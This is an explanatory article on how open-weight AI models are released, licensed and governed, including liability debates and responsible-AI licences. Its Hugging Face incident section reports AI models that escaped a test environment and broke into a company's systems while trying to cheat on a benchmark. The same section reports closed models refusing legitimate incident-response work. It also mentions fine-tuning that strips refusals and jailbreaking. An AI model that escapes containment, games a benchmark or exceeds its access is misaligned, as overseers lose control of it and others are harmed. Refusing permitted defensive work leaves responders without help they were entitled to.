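# Governance norms for sharing and restricting open-weight AI models

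## Open weights and how their release differs from other publishing

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, called weights, the public can download, run and change. Companies in the United States, China and France lead in releasing such models, and businesses, universities and hobbyists around the world build on them. More than half of the foundation models (large general-purpose models that others adapt) on the market in 2025 were open-weight, according to *AI openness*, an article on the AI policy site of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. A developer that puts weights online gives up most of its control over what people do with them. Governments, companies and researchers therefore disagree about who should decide on a release, and on what conditions.

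### What weights are and what a download allows

A language model converts text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and predicts the next piece of text. The weights are, roughly, the numbers it multiplies by. During training, a computer adjusts them repeatedly to improve the predictions, and the developer then fixes their values. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, explains that these values determine how the model interprets an input and what it produces.

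Training a model's weights costs far more than copying them. *Introducing Olmicro* (2026) reports that the American research institute Ai2 trained a small model of 2.7 billion weights in about a week, using 16 machines with eight specialised processors each. Anyone can now download the model as a file of a few gigabytes.

Nobody can read a file of model weights the way a programmer reads code. In its answers to questions about *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, the Open Source Initiative contrasts a model with the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. People wrote the kernel line by line, and others can study that code and rebuild the program from it. A model's behaviour comes from training, and even its makers often cannot predict or explain it. To learn what a model can do, people have to run and test it.

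Someone who has downloaded a model can run it without an internet connection, give it confidential data, keep the same version for years and train it further for their own tasks. No company sees or counts their requests. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) lists these as benefits of running a model locally and the lack of monitoring as a corresponding risk, because malicious users get the same privacy as legitimate users such as hospitals.

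They also separate release from access, because most people may be unable to run a model even when its file is free. Their example is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights. At one byte per weight, it takes up 405 gigabytes of memory and needs at least eight high-end graphics processors, which cost about $200,000, not including the servers. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights according to Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), so it would need about 2.8 terabytes at one byte per weight. A model with 27 billion weights would need 27 gigabytes, which a powerful home computer can hold. Renting machines by the hour makes the larger models easier to run. Still, among models of known size on the hosting platform Hugging Face, those under one billion weights account for 83% of all downloads to date and those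 over 100 billion for 1%, as the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026).

### The parties that handle a model

Four or five other parties may stand between a model's developer and the person who types a question. For example, the Chinese company Alibaba trains and releases a family of models called Qwen. A hosting platform stores the files for download. Hugging Face, one such platform, held more than three million public models by late 2026, according to *Hugging Face报告* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Other people download Qwen, alter it and upload the resulting derivative models. Cloud companies run the original or a derivative on their own machines and sell access to it. Software firms build that access, or the files themselves, into products, whose users may never learn which model they are using.

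People who modify models do a large share of the work. 凤凰网 reports more than 170,000 Qwen derivatives. Hugging Face (2026) found in its spring survey that individuals and small groups without a company behind them accounted for 39% of downloads on its platform in 2025, up from 17% before 2022. Many of them specialise in compressing models to fit on ordinary computers. Large firms also modify models. According to 华尔街见闻, most of the American open models above 100 billion weights released between January and July 2026 were Chinese models that someone had trained further, compressed, converted to another format or adapted to particular chips.

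Responsibility for harm is hard to assign because a model may have passed through a developer in one country, a platform in another and a modifier known only by a username. A duty that binds Alibaba does not automatically apply to the people who make derivatives of its models. But 1.5% of the model repositories on Hugging Face receive 99.2% of the downloads, so a rule that applied only to the most popular models would still cover most of what people run.

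### From closed service to open source

Developers have more choices than "open" and "closed". The standard map of them comes from Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. Irene Solaiman, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, looked at releases from 2018 to 2022 and set out six levels:

- **Fully closed.** Nobody outside the developer can use the model, and outsiders may not know that it exists.
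- **Gradual or staged.** The developer widens access over time, as OpenAI did in 2019 with the language model GPT-2.
- **Hosted.** People use the model through a web page or chat window on the developer's servers, and can do only what that interface allows.
- **Cloud or API.** Other programs send requests to the developer's servers through an application programming interface (API). This gives researchers more room, and the developer can still track and limit use.
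- **Downloadable.** People can take the weights away, while the developer holds back other parts, often the training data.
- **Fully open.** Every component is public, including the data and the code.

Staged release is a schedule for widening access through the other levels. Gated access, where the developer approves each user or makes them accept conditions, can apply to a hosted service, an API or a download. It works much less well for a download, because a service can cut off a customer who breaks the rules, but someone who has received a file can pass it on. Solaiman calls gating of downloads unreliable for that reason, though still of some use as an obstacle. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model before the planned release of the weights, which leaked 12 days later.

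Three models from 2026 illustrate the range of openness. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is offered through an API, so customers pay for each request and never hold the weights. Kimi K3's weights can be downloaded. Ai2's Olmicro, a set of five models published on 30 November 2026, is fully open, and Ai2 also released the training data, the code, the evaluation results and 1,707 snapshots of the weights from different points in training. In Solaiman's survey, large companies tended to keep their powerful models closed. Kimi K3 is an example of how that has changed, and the best downloadable models now trail the best closed ones by months. Full openness is still rare among large models, and the largest Olmicro model has about a thousandth as many weights as Kimi K3.

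"Open source" covers only some downloadable models, though people often use it for all of them. The Open Source Initiative defined the term for AI in 2024. Under the final version, as reported in ADMIN Magazine's *Open Source AI Definition Now Available*, anyone may study, modify and share an open-source AI system, and use it for any purpose without asking permission. The release candidate for version 1.0 of *The Open Source AI Definition* requires developers to supply what people need to modify the system: the weights and other parameters, the complete code for training and running the model, and "data information", meaning enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

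Requiring data information is weaker than requiring the data itself. A developer has to share the training data it may legally pass on, and say where others can find or buy data that is available elsewhere. For data that cannot be shared at all, such as patient records, a detailed description is enough. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, objects that the training data is the source code of a neural network, so a definition that lets developers withhold some of it makes no sense. The Open Source Initiative replies that practitioners do not usually go back to the original data when they modify a trained model, and that a stricter rule would shut open-source AI out of fields like medicine. The Initiative has the stronger argument about modification, since people have made the many Qwen derivatives without Alibaba's training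 data. But Schneier's objection holds for studying a model, because an outsider who finds a bias cannot trace it to its origin without seeing the training data.

Even by the looser standard, few prominent models qualify. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data information the definition requires. James Landay, a director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, told the institute that a model with public weights and a hidden origin is only "open distribution." But the missing data matters little in most disputes over harm, because a person who wants to misuse a model needs the weights and the means to run them, and open-weight and open-source releases both supply the weights.

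### What sets a released model apart

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot recall them afterwards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of the subject. Its account is somewhat more credible because one of the two organisations behind it, the Chinese company Z.AI, releases large open models itself. In 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 and a sister model, Mythos 5, offline, and Anthropic could comply because the models ran on servers under its control. If Moonshot AI deleted its open model Kimi K3 from every website, the copies on other people's disks would still work. A corrected version would help only those who chose to install it. Hugging Face reports that active engagement with a new open model lasts about six weeks on average.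 This decline in use reduces the number of people exposed to an old flaw, but it does not stop someone who wants the old version because of the flaw.

**Anyone can alter the model.** Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and those refusals depend on the same weights the user now holds. Further training can weaken or remove the refusals, and it takes far less data and computing power than the original training did. Anyone who does this can upload the altered model for others to use. Tse and colleagues add that it also happens by accident, when someone trains a model on harmless data and weakens its safeguards without noticing. They expect deliberate misuse of the largest models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because altering and running such models takes expensive hardware and expertise.

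**The same model file can serve harmless and harmful purposes.** A language model that corrects grammar and translates letters can also write phishing messages, to use Solaiman's examples. A model that finds security holes helps both people who want to fix them and people who want to break in. The provider of a closed service can look at a request or a customer's record and decide whether to refuse. The developer of an open model makes one decision for all users and future uses, and cannot see afterwards how the model is used. A derivative trained for a single purpose is less ambiguous, since its name and description may make that purpose clear.

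The habits and rules of publishing grew up around other things, chiefly speech and software, so it helps to set a model beside each.

| | Social media post | Software package | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | The platform can delete it; copies survive, but usually reach fewer people | The author can withdraw it and issue a fix; old copies run until users update | The host can delete it; downloaded copies keep working, and fixes are optional |
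| Alteration | Anyone can edit a copy, and readers can judge the new text for themselves | Anyone with the source code can change it, and others can read the changes | Anyone with enough computing power can retrain it; the new numbers do not show what changed |
| Harmless and harmful use | A moderator can usually judge the content by reading it | Some tools serve attackers and defenders, but the code shows what they do | The same weights serve a vast range of uses, and the user's request decides which |

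Open-source software is a closer comparison. Nobody can recall a popular open-source program either, so permanence alone does not justify treating models differently. The larger differences are that reviewers cannot read a model and that models have such broad uses. A moderator who removes a post, or a programmer who rejects a dangerous change to a package, can read what they are rejecting. A platform that receives new weights has only the uploader's description and whatever tests it has the resources to run. However, hardware limits the use of models more than the use of software, since almost any computer can run almost any program, while the strongest models still need equipment that few individuals own.

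### Rules, customs and the main positions

Governance norms for open weights are of four kinds: law, platform policy, licences and professional custom. A country's courts and regulators enforce its laws. A hosting platform's policy binds the people who upload and download there, but a banned user can try another site. A licence sets out the terms a developer attaches to the weights and is passed on with the file, although the Open Source Initiative takes no position on whether copyright covers weights. Professional custom is what developers and researchers expect of one another, such as publishing documentation and test results with a release. Few customs were established when Solaiman surveyed them in 2023. No standards body existed for model releases, and natural language processing researchers split about evenly on whether developers bear ethical responsibility for later misuse. Garrido-Merchán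 (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, argues that technical design governs too, since withholding weights constrains people as effectively as a written rule would. Such design is a way of putting norms into effect, and any of the four kinds may call for it.

There are five main positions on what these norms should be. Advocates of release by default would let developers publish weights as programmers publish open-source code, and would deal with misuse when it occurs. Others accept wide release but want the licence to forbid certain uses. A third group would rely on hosting platforms, which can remove a harmful model or restrict who may download it. Some researchers and companies want developers to show that a model is safe before releasing its weights, and some people want governments to restrict the most capable weights by law. These positions can overlap. For example,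 a person may favour default release for small models and legal limits for the largest. Much of the disagreement is about how much a release adds to the harm people can already do, and whether any safeguard can survive when others are free to change the weights. People also disagree about whether to set fixed rules that everyone can know in advance or policies that officials or companies can revise as evidence comes in.

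## The case for release by default, as in open-source software

Advocates of release by default would let developers publish weights without permission or prior proof of safety. They mostly accept that open models can do harm, but argue that access benefits a great many people, that harm usually depends on what someone builds or does with a model, and that software has done well under similar customs since the 1980s. Open-source programs now support most of the internet, as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from the technology industry, points out.

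### The norms of open-source software

An open-source licence lets anyone use, study, change and share a program for any purpose. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, stresses that the original developer generally cannot revoke this permission for people who have already downloaded the software. A company can therefore build on a program without fearing that its author will change the terms, and can maintain the program itself if the author loses interest.

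Anyone can also read the code and look for mistakes. Attackers can find the same mistakes, so programmers have long argued about whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) quotes the US cybersecurity agency CISA on the hardest case, tools that serve both attack and defence. CISA describes a general consensus among security specialists that publishing such tools helps defenders more than it hurts them, because adversaries often get them anyway.

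When someone finds a serious flaw in open-source software, custom determines who is told and when. Drupal, a widely used open-source program for running websites, has a security team that receives reports of flaws privately. The team keeps the flaw secret while programmers prepare a fix, then publishes the fix and a warning together and tells site owners to upgrade. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, gives site owners a fair chance to protect themselves before attackers learn of the flaw.

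Finally, people who give code away do not normally pay for the damage it causes. Open-source licences usually disclaim liability, and lawmakers have partly accepted this. Slater reports that the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security duties for digital products, largely leaves out free software supplied outside commercial activity. The Act has lighter rules for "open-source software stewards", such as foundations that look after a project.

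### What people gain from access to weights

Some safety research is impossible without the weights. Customers of a closed service see only the model's text, but anyone with the weights can also record the numbers that each layer passes on. Researchers interpret these numbers with sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to express each layer's output as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Many of the patterns seem to match a recognisable idea, so researchers can check which ideas were active when the model gave a bad answer. Google DeepMind published a ready-made set of these tools, Gemma Scope, for its open model Gemma 2.

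François and colleagues give that example in the proceedings of a meeting that Mozilla and Columbia University held in San Francisco in November 2024. More than 45 people attended, including some from companies that release or host open models. The proceedings also cite representation engineering, a way of reading and adjusting a model's internal states, which improved results on a standard test of truthfulness by 18%. Even partial access helps, because a researcher may need the probability a model assigns to each answer to measure how well it separates dangerous messages from harmless ones, and some commercial services did not supply these probabilities.

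Research is the best-supported benefit of release, but it justifies releasing some capable models more clearly than releasing all of them. Researchers working on Gemma 2 do not need the weights of the strongest model on the market unless the behaviour they are studying appears only in stronger models. The Columbia participants also concentrated on careless deployment and misuse by people with little skill, which they think the debate over openness neglects. They may be right, but their findings have little bearing on skilled attackers, whom advocates of restriction worry about most.

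The evidence is more limited for languages that commercial developers neglect. Speakers of a small language can train a downloaded model further on their own texts, whereas the provider of a closed model decides which languages to support. François and colleagues list linguistic diversity as one of the aims of open safety work. But they report a shortage of multilingual safety tests, so a community that adapts a model to its language may have no good way to check whether the safeguards still work in that language.

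Running a model locally protects information that its owner is not allowed to, or would rather not, send to another company. The law firm Mishcon de Reya names sensitive data, regulated work and authorised security testing as professional uses for which open models remain important. In 2024, the US telecommunications agency NTIA listed use without data sharing among the benefits of open weights. Local use also avoids the delay of sending a request to a distant data centre. This may add only a few tens of milliseconds, which nobody notices in a chat, but Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) gives electric vehicles and search-and-rescue drones as cases where the delay is unacceptable. Such devices can run only fairly small models, so speed is a poor argument for releasing the largest ones.

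Public weights increase competition because any company with servers can sell access to the same model. Amazon, Microsoft and specialists such as Together AI and Fireworks all do so, and their rivalry pushes prices towards the cost of computing, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026). Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, objects that free models discourage investment in better ones. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, answers with the example of Linux, a free operating system that reproduced many functions of Windows. Android and much cloud computing were built on Linux, and companies there found other things to sell. Stout adds that customers will keep paying for the most advanced models if they still value them. This answer gives little attention to timing, since a company may have a valuable lead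 for three months and still not recover its training costs if a free model catches up in the fourth.

### Defence and the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 an AI system broke into Hugging Face, and advocates of open weights have cited the case ever since. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder got in through the software that processes uploaded datasets, collected credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. It reached a limited set of internal datasets, but staff found no sign that it had tampered with public models.

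The intruder, an autonomous agent, left a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyze the log with leading closed models through commercial APIs. This required submitting large amounts of real attack code, which the providers' safeguards blocked because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, on their own machines. They used it to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys, which took hours instead of the usual days.

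The first disclosure did not name the closed models. According to Fortune (2026), a later Hugging Face report said staff had tried Anthropic's Claude Opus and Claude Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". Brookings adds that the staff used a version of GLM-5.2 compressed by the chipmaker Nvidia. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said in an interview for Forlini (2026), *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission."

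A closed provider could stop the refusals by approving known security teams in advance and letting them submit attack code, but it would still receive the victim's data. Because Hugging Face ran the model itself, neither the attacker's data nor the credentials in it left the company. A hosted service can't offer that by changing its safeguards. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable local model ready before an incident, but says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

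Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible for the intrusion and had escaped from a test environment. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that they broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a benchmark, and that OpenAI had not yet released one of them in any form. Keeping the weights private had not prevented the escape. But the incident doesn't show what would happen if every attacker could download models of that strength. Delangue answers that attackers already use agents and ignore guardrails, so defenders need the same capabilities.

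Stout also argues more broadly that a $200-a-month subscription cannot protect billions of devices, whereas local open models could check messages for phishing and review logs cheaply. DARPA, the US military's research agency, released the security systems from its AI Cyber Challenge as open source, and Stout gives this need as one reason. Neither the Hugging Face case nor the DARPA release shows how much the same models help attackers.

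### The industry letter of July 2026

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* on 24 July 2026, eight days after Hugging Face's disclosure, while American officials were discussing limits on Chinese models. Nvidia's copy, the launch version, also lists Hugging Face, IBM, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, and Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories by 3 August. OpenAI's signature was a surprise because Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported only days before that the two companies shared a position. Anthropic was the only leading AI lab that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

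The letter's signatories argue that start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on open models without training their own or paying top prices for every task. They expect competition among developers to spread to cloud services, chips and applications. Customers who hold the weights, they add, can keep control of their data and avoid depending on a single supplier. They ask the government to widen access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and tests, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also defend distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. In *Open letters about AI development* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison called this defence the one surprising point in the letter.

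The signatories concede that "open weights carry real and distinct risks". The developer loses control after release, and other people's altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. The signatories argue that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers, that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that reliance on a few closed models creates single points of failure. These arguments offer no way to regain control after release. They are reasons to think that the benefits may outweigh its loss, but the letter contains no data for comparing the two. Nvidia made a slightly different argument three days later when it launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of companies that promotes open models for defence, and said that the risks of misuse "are not unique to open systems". That is true of misuse in general, but publishing a model's weights does make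 the model difficult to recall.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied on 27 July. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and agreed with much of what the signatories say about access, competition and customers' control. He disputed the claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and wants to settle the matter for each sufficiently capable model by testing it before release.

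Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to models that only it holds, and Nvidia, as Axios points out, sells more chips when more people run models. Critics of Anthropic and OpenAI, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, warn of regulatory capture, meaning safety rules that protect the largest companies from competitors. These interests do not refute anyone's argument, but they make the number of signatures weak evidence that open release is safe, since many of the signatories sell chips, computing or products that would benefit from cheap models.

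### How far the norms carry over to models

The open-source norm of permitting use for any purpose is the easiest to apply to model weights. People who have downloaded weights under an open licence can go on using them if the developer changes course, just as they can with a program. Some developers would rather forbid certain uses, and that view has defenders. It is harder to judge whether society can safely allow unrestricted use. CISA's argument about security tools gives some reason to think it can, but the argument depends partly on adversaries getting the tools anyway. That is plausible for a model much like others already in circulation but doubtful for one well ahead of them. CISA also acknowledged that nobody can anticipate every use of AI.

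The case for public inspection of open-source software is weaker for open-weight models, because reviewers have to test a model instead of reading it. Defenders of openness reply that the proper comparison is with closed models, whose inner workings only the developer's staff can examine. Outsiders with the weights can study internal states, run thousands of tests without risking account suspension, and repeat a test years later on exactly the same model. This comparison seems right, but testing does not give the assurance that comes from reading code, because it shows only how the model behaved on the inputs tested.

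Finding a flaw in a model also does less to fix it than finding one in software. A programmer who spots a bug can often fix it in a few lines that others can check. Fixing a model usually takes more training and then new tests, since the training may have disturbed something else. For example, the Manhattan Institute notes that independent testers found Chinese open models far easier to hijack or jailbreak than American ones, yet developers increasingly start with them.

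Defenders answer that much of the repair can happen outside the weights. A company that builds a product can filter the model's inputs and outputs and limit what the product can do. Slater cites the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that safety depends on the surrounding system as well as on the model. François and colleagues agree, but report that the available safety tools often duplicate one another and do not work together. This affects users of open models most, because most closed services come with some safeguards built in. Filters also protect people only if the builder wants them, and someone who runs a model in order to misuse it will leave them out.

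Coordinated disclosure has a similar problem. Drupal's method works because an attack would hurt the people who run the software, so they have good reason to install the fix. The same is true of some flaws in models. If hidden instructions on a web page can take over an open model, the company using the model is the victim and will want the corrected version. But a person who wants the model's help with a crime will keep the old version.

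In computer security, a good reply is that people can fix the target instead of the model. If a model finds a hole in a web server, programmers can close it, and open models can help many teams do so quickly. Old copies of the model can then do less harm, although servers that nobody updates remain exposed. Biology has no equivalent fix. Amodei fears that a sufficiently capable model could quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. The software analogy is therefore much stronger for cyberattacks than for pandemics.

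### Who should answer for harm

Defenders of release by default most want to refine the norm that frees software authors from liability. *Responsibility follows control* (2026), by Drupal founder Dries Buytaert, proposes replacing general immunity with the principle that each party should answer for the choices it controls. The developer of a model controls its training, testing and release. A hosting platform controls what it tells users about a model's origin, how it checks uploaded files and what access restrictions it enforces. A product builder decides which data and tools the model can reach and which actions need a person's approval. Users would answer for deliberate misuse.

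Buytaert gives the example of a program that writes code. Its model may generate a command that would delete a database, but whether the command runs depends on the permissions the program's builder and the database's owner have set. Road safety divides duties in the same way. Manufacturers certify their cars, drivers must pass a test, and in many states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later causes harm.

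Slater defends much the same idea using a 2025 California law that requires operating system providers to ask users' ages when they set up an account and to pass an age range to applications. The requirement suits Apple or Microsoft, but many versions of Linux come from volunteers and have no central accounts, so their makers would have had to redesign them. Legislators then revised the text to exclude those who distribute software under licences that let recipients copy, redistribute and modify it. Slater concludes that duties should match what an actor knows and controls, and that openness alone should not justify an exemption.

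The principle leaves a gap for open weights. Stout would put the burden on firms that provide access to models, because they can see accounts, payments and patterns of requests, and so can stop abuse most easily. But when people run downloaded weights on their own machines, no such firm exists. Only the wrongdoer is in control, and the police may not find them, nor could they pay for a large disaster. The principle then implies that the burden should fall on the developer, who made the last decision that anyone else could influence.

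Buytaert accepts this for the worst cases. If a model made mass-casualty harm much easier, its release could be the last moment at which anyone had meaningful control. Buytaert argues that a government should then be able to block publication, given clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than other models and tools already do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger instead of moving the release to another country. By July 2026, Buytaert had seen no public evidence that any open model met the first condition, but expected one to do so in time. Some American legislators want the government to have broader powers. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that three bills, one still a draft, would let it block dangerous models.

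The law on damages is just as unsettled. The White House proposed in March 2026 that states should not penalise AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct, PBS reported. The law firm Proskauer called this something like a liability shield and compared it with Section 230, the American rule against treating online platforms as the publishers of what their users post. In October, Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

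Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, rejects special treatment for people who give models away. Charities were once immune from lawsuits by people they injured, a doctrine that courts and scholars have since discredited. Choi sees the same mistake in exemptions for open-source AI, since a generous gift can still be careless. This is a serious objection to blanket immunity, but a weaker one to Buytaert's principle, under which a developer would still answer for poor testing. The exemption for volunteers also fits the field badly because companies release many of the leading open models, often to attract customers or sell related services. These companies could hardly claim an exemption meant for software outside commercial activity.

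A safe harbour is a compromise in which the law protects a company from a certain kind of liability if it meets stated conditions. Public Knowledge (2024), an American advocacy group, raised the idea for open models when discussing product liability, with certification and testing as the conditions. It would reward developers for taking care before release and spare them an open-ended risk of lawsuits over what others later do with their models. Its value to the public would depend on how rigorous the tests were, because a developer could pass a weak test and gain protection without making its model much safer.

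The Manhattan Institute proposed a different safe harbour in October 2026. It would protect companies from antitrust law, which can treat cooperation between competitors as illegal, but would not change their liability for harm. The leading American labs want this protection so that they can work together against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. In exchange, labs that used it would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passed an independent risk evaluation. Developers could then plan around American releases, which are now voluntary and irregular. But release would no longer be the default if every model had to pass an evaluation first, so supporters of open weights would give up part of their position in return for a steadier supply of models.

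## The case for release with use restrictions in the licence

Some developers publish weights under a licence that lets anyone download the model but forbids harmful uses, so that they keep a legal say over what people do with it. Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2020) argued for such licences in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*. They noted that leading academic venues expected researchers to release code and models with their papers, while the organisations that worried about misuse had mostly proposed ethical guidelines. A licence could make such guidelines legally enforceable.

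Licences of this kind, called responsible AI licences or RAILs, spread quickly. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) reports that 0.54% of model repositories on Hugging Face used a licence from OpenRAIL, the best-known RAIL family, in late September 2022. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) reports that 12.1% of models used responsible AI licences and 61.5% used open-source licences. The later RAIL figure may cover a wider set of licences, so the growth is probably smaller than it looks.

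### How a responsible AI licence works

The core of the licence is a list of banned uses. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) examines 77 clauses from seven licences and finds that nearly all of them prohibit a use, a few with caveats. Stable Diffusion's licence, for example, bans harming others, breaking the law and deceiving people. It also restricts discrimination, exploitation and some medical, legal and automated uses, according to a comparison in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Many of these lists resemble one another, but later drafters have added, dropped and reworded clauses, so a company that builds on three models may have to compare all their lists.

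A ban on a particular use would achieve little if anyone could retrain the model and publish the result without the ban. OpenRAIL licences therefore require people who share a derivative to apply the same restrictions to it. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which governed earlier models in its Gemma family, let people add their own terms to a modified model as long as these did not conflict with Google's, so they could not permit uses that Google had forbidden.

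The meaning of "derivative" is not always clear. Chae and colleagues point out that the term could cover a model trained on another model's outputs, or even the outputs themselves. *Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes speech models for Central Kurdish whose developers started from weights with a non-commercial restriction and released their own models under a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use and the sharing of derivatives. Yet the models' page includes an invitation to use them in a way that those terms may prohibit. No court has decided what counts as a derivative of a model under such a licence, so users have to guess.

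The usual penalty for a breach is losing the licence. Meta's terms for Llama 4 provide for termination, and Google's Gemma terms let the company restrict a user's access. If the user carries on anyway, the developer's position depends on whether copyright protects weights. If it does, copying the model after termination is infringement, and the developer can sue even someone who never accepted the terms. Chae and colleagues think copyright protection is unlikely because copyright requires a human author, though no court has settled the point. Without copyright, the developer has to rely mainly on contract law, which generally binds only people who agreed to the terms, so someone who receives the file from a friend may have no obligation to the developer. American courts have also been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to.

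### Why open-source tradition rejects limits on use

The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source software forbids discrimination against fields of endeavour. A licence that allowed use of a program in universities but not in armies would not meet this definition. The Initiative's newer definition of open-source AI also rules out such restrictions.

There are practical reasons for the rule. Programmers combine code from hundreds of sources, and a separate list of banned uses for each would make it hard to know how the finished product may be used. Broad bans block useful work too. A clause against medical uses could stop a seller of fake cures, but it could also stop a clinic from using a model to summarise patients' notes. The developer also decides alone what to forbid. The Chinese company DeepSeek has barred military uses in its licence, although most governments consider some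 military uses legitimate. Chae and colleagues cite a stricter test from Klyman, who has studied developers' use policies. Under that test, a restriction on conduct is defensible only if it is clear, predictable and proportionate, and if society strongly agrees that the conduct is wrong.

The drafters of responsible AI licences reply that developers should standardise the clauses and fit them to particular high-risk fields, such as healthcare. Companies could then learn one set of terms, as they have with the main open-source licences, and a clinic would face rules written with clinics in mind. This answers much of the practical objection but doesn't settle who should decide which uses to restrict. Klyman's test makes that problem worse for the drafters. The law usually already forbids uses that nearly everyone agrees are wrong, such as fraud. A licence adds most where the law is silent,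 for example on some kinds of surveillance, but people are more likely to disagree about those uses.

### What current licences require

The terms of four prominent releases differ widely.

| Model | Licence | Uses the terms forbid | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (Google, 2026) | Apache 2.0 | None | People who redistribute the model must include the licence, keep notices and mark changes |
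| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI, 2025) | MIT licence with one added paragraph | None | Very large commercial products must display the model's name |
| Llama 4 (Meta, 2025) | Meta's own community licence | Harm, lawbreaking and deception, among others | A breach can end the licence |
| Apertus 1.5 (Swiss universities, 2026) | Apache 2.0, with a separate acceptable-use policy | Those listed in the policy | Users must accept both documents and share contact details before downloading |

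Apache 2.0 and MIT are permissive open-source licences, which let people do almost anything with the work as long as they keep certain notices. Google's earlier Gemma terms listed prohibited uses, but the company dropped these restrictions when it chose Apache 2.0. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) gives the "well-understood terms" of a standard licence as the reason for the change.

The paragraph Moonshot AI added to the licence for Kimi K2, which Willison quotes, requires credit and does not address harm. Products that use the model or its derivatives must prominently show "Kimi K2" to their users if they have more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue.

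Apertus 1.5 combines an open licence with use rules. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released it in July 2026, and CSCS (2026) advertises that the licence allows research and commercial use. Visitors to the model's download page, swiss-ai's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, must share their email address and username and click "Agree" to confirm that they have read and accept both the Apache licence and the acceptable-use policy. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) explain in *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* that the gate records this assent and gives the developers a way to send deployers updates. The contact list is useful because the developers advise people to download new weights every six months as they deal with requests to delete personal data.

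The click gives the Swiss developers much better evidence of agreement than a link would, but only for people who download the model from that page. A participant in *Apertus*, an Open Source Initiative forum thread about the first version, explained that someone who has accepted the policy can redistribute the model under Apache 2.0, and the recipients then need to follow only Apache 2.0. Chae and colleagues, writing about Apache 2.0 in general, similarly conclude that it leaves no room for further limits on use, because it grants broad rights and gives a complete list of conditions for redistribution.

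Some people pass the policy on anyway. The maker of *apertus v1.5 8b text*, a version of the smaller Apertus model without image and audio input, added a matching gate that approves everyone automatically. Alibaba has published a usage policy on its website, but Qwen's model pages and licences do not refer to it, so many people who download Qwen have probably never seen it.

### How restrictions fare as people modify models

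*A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measured how often restrictions survive when people modify models and upload them again. It used the public records of 2,142,823 model repositories on Hugging Face, collected in October 2025.

To trace descent, they first checked the field where uploaders can name the model they started from. They then searched each model's description for phrases such as "fine-tuned from", and its name for endings that indicate a compressed copy. They matched the results against the full list of models and removed likely errors, such as models that a page listed only for comparison in a table of test scores. This produced 1,033,781 links between parent and child models. Against an AI judge's reading of 417 repositories, the method scored 94% on a measure that accounts for both missed and false links.

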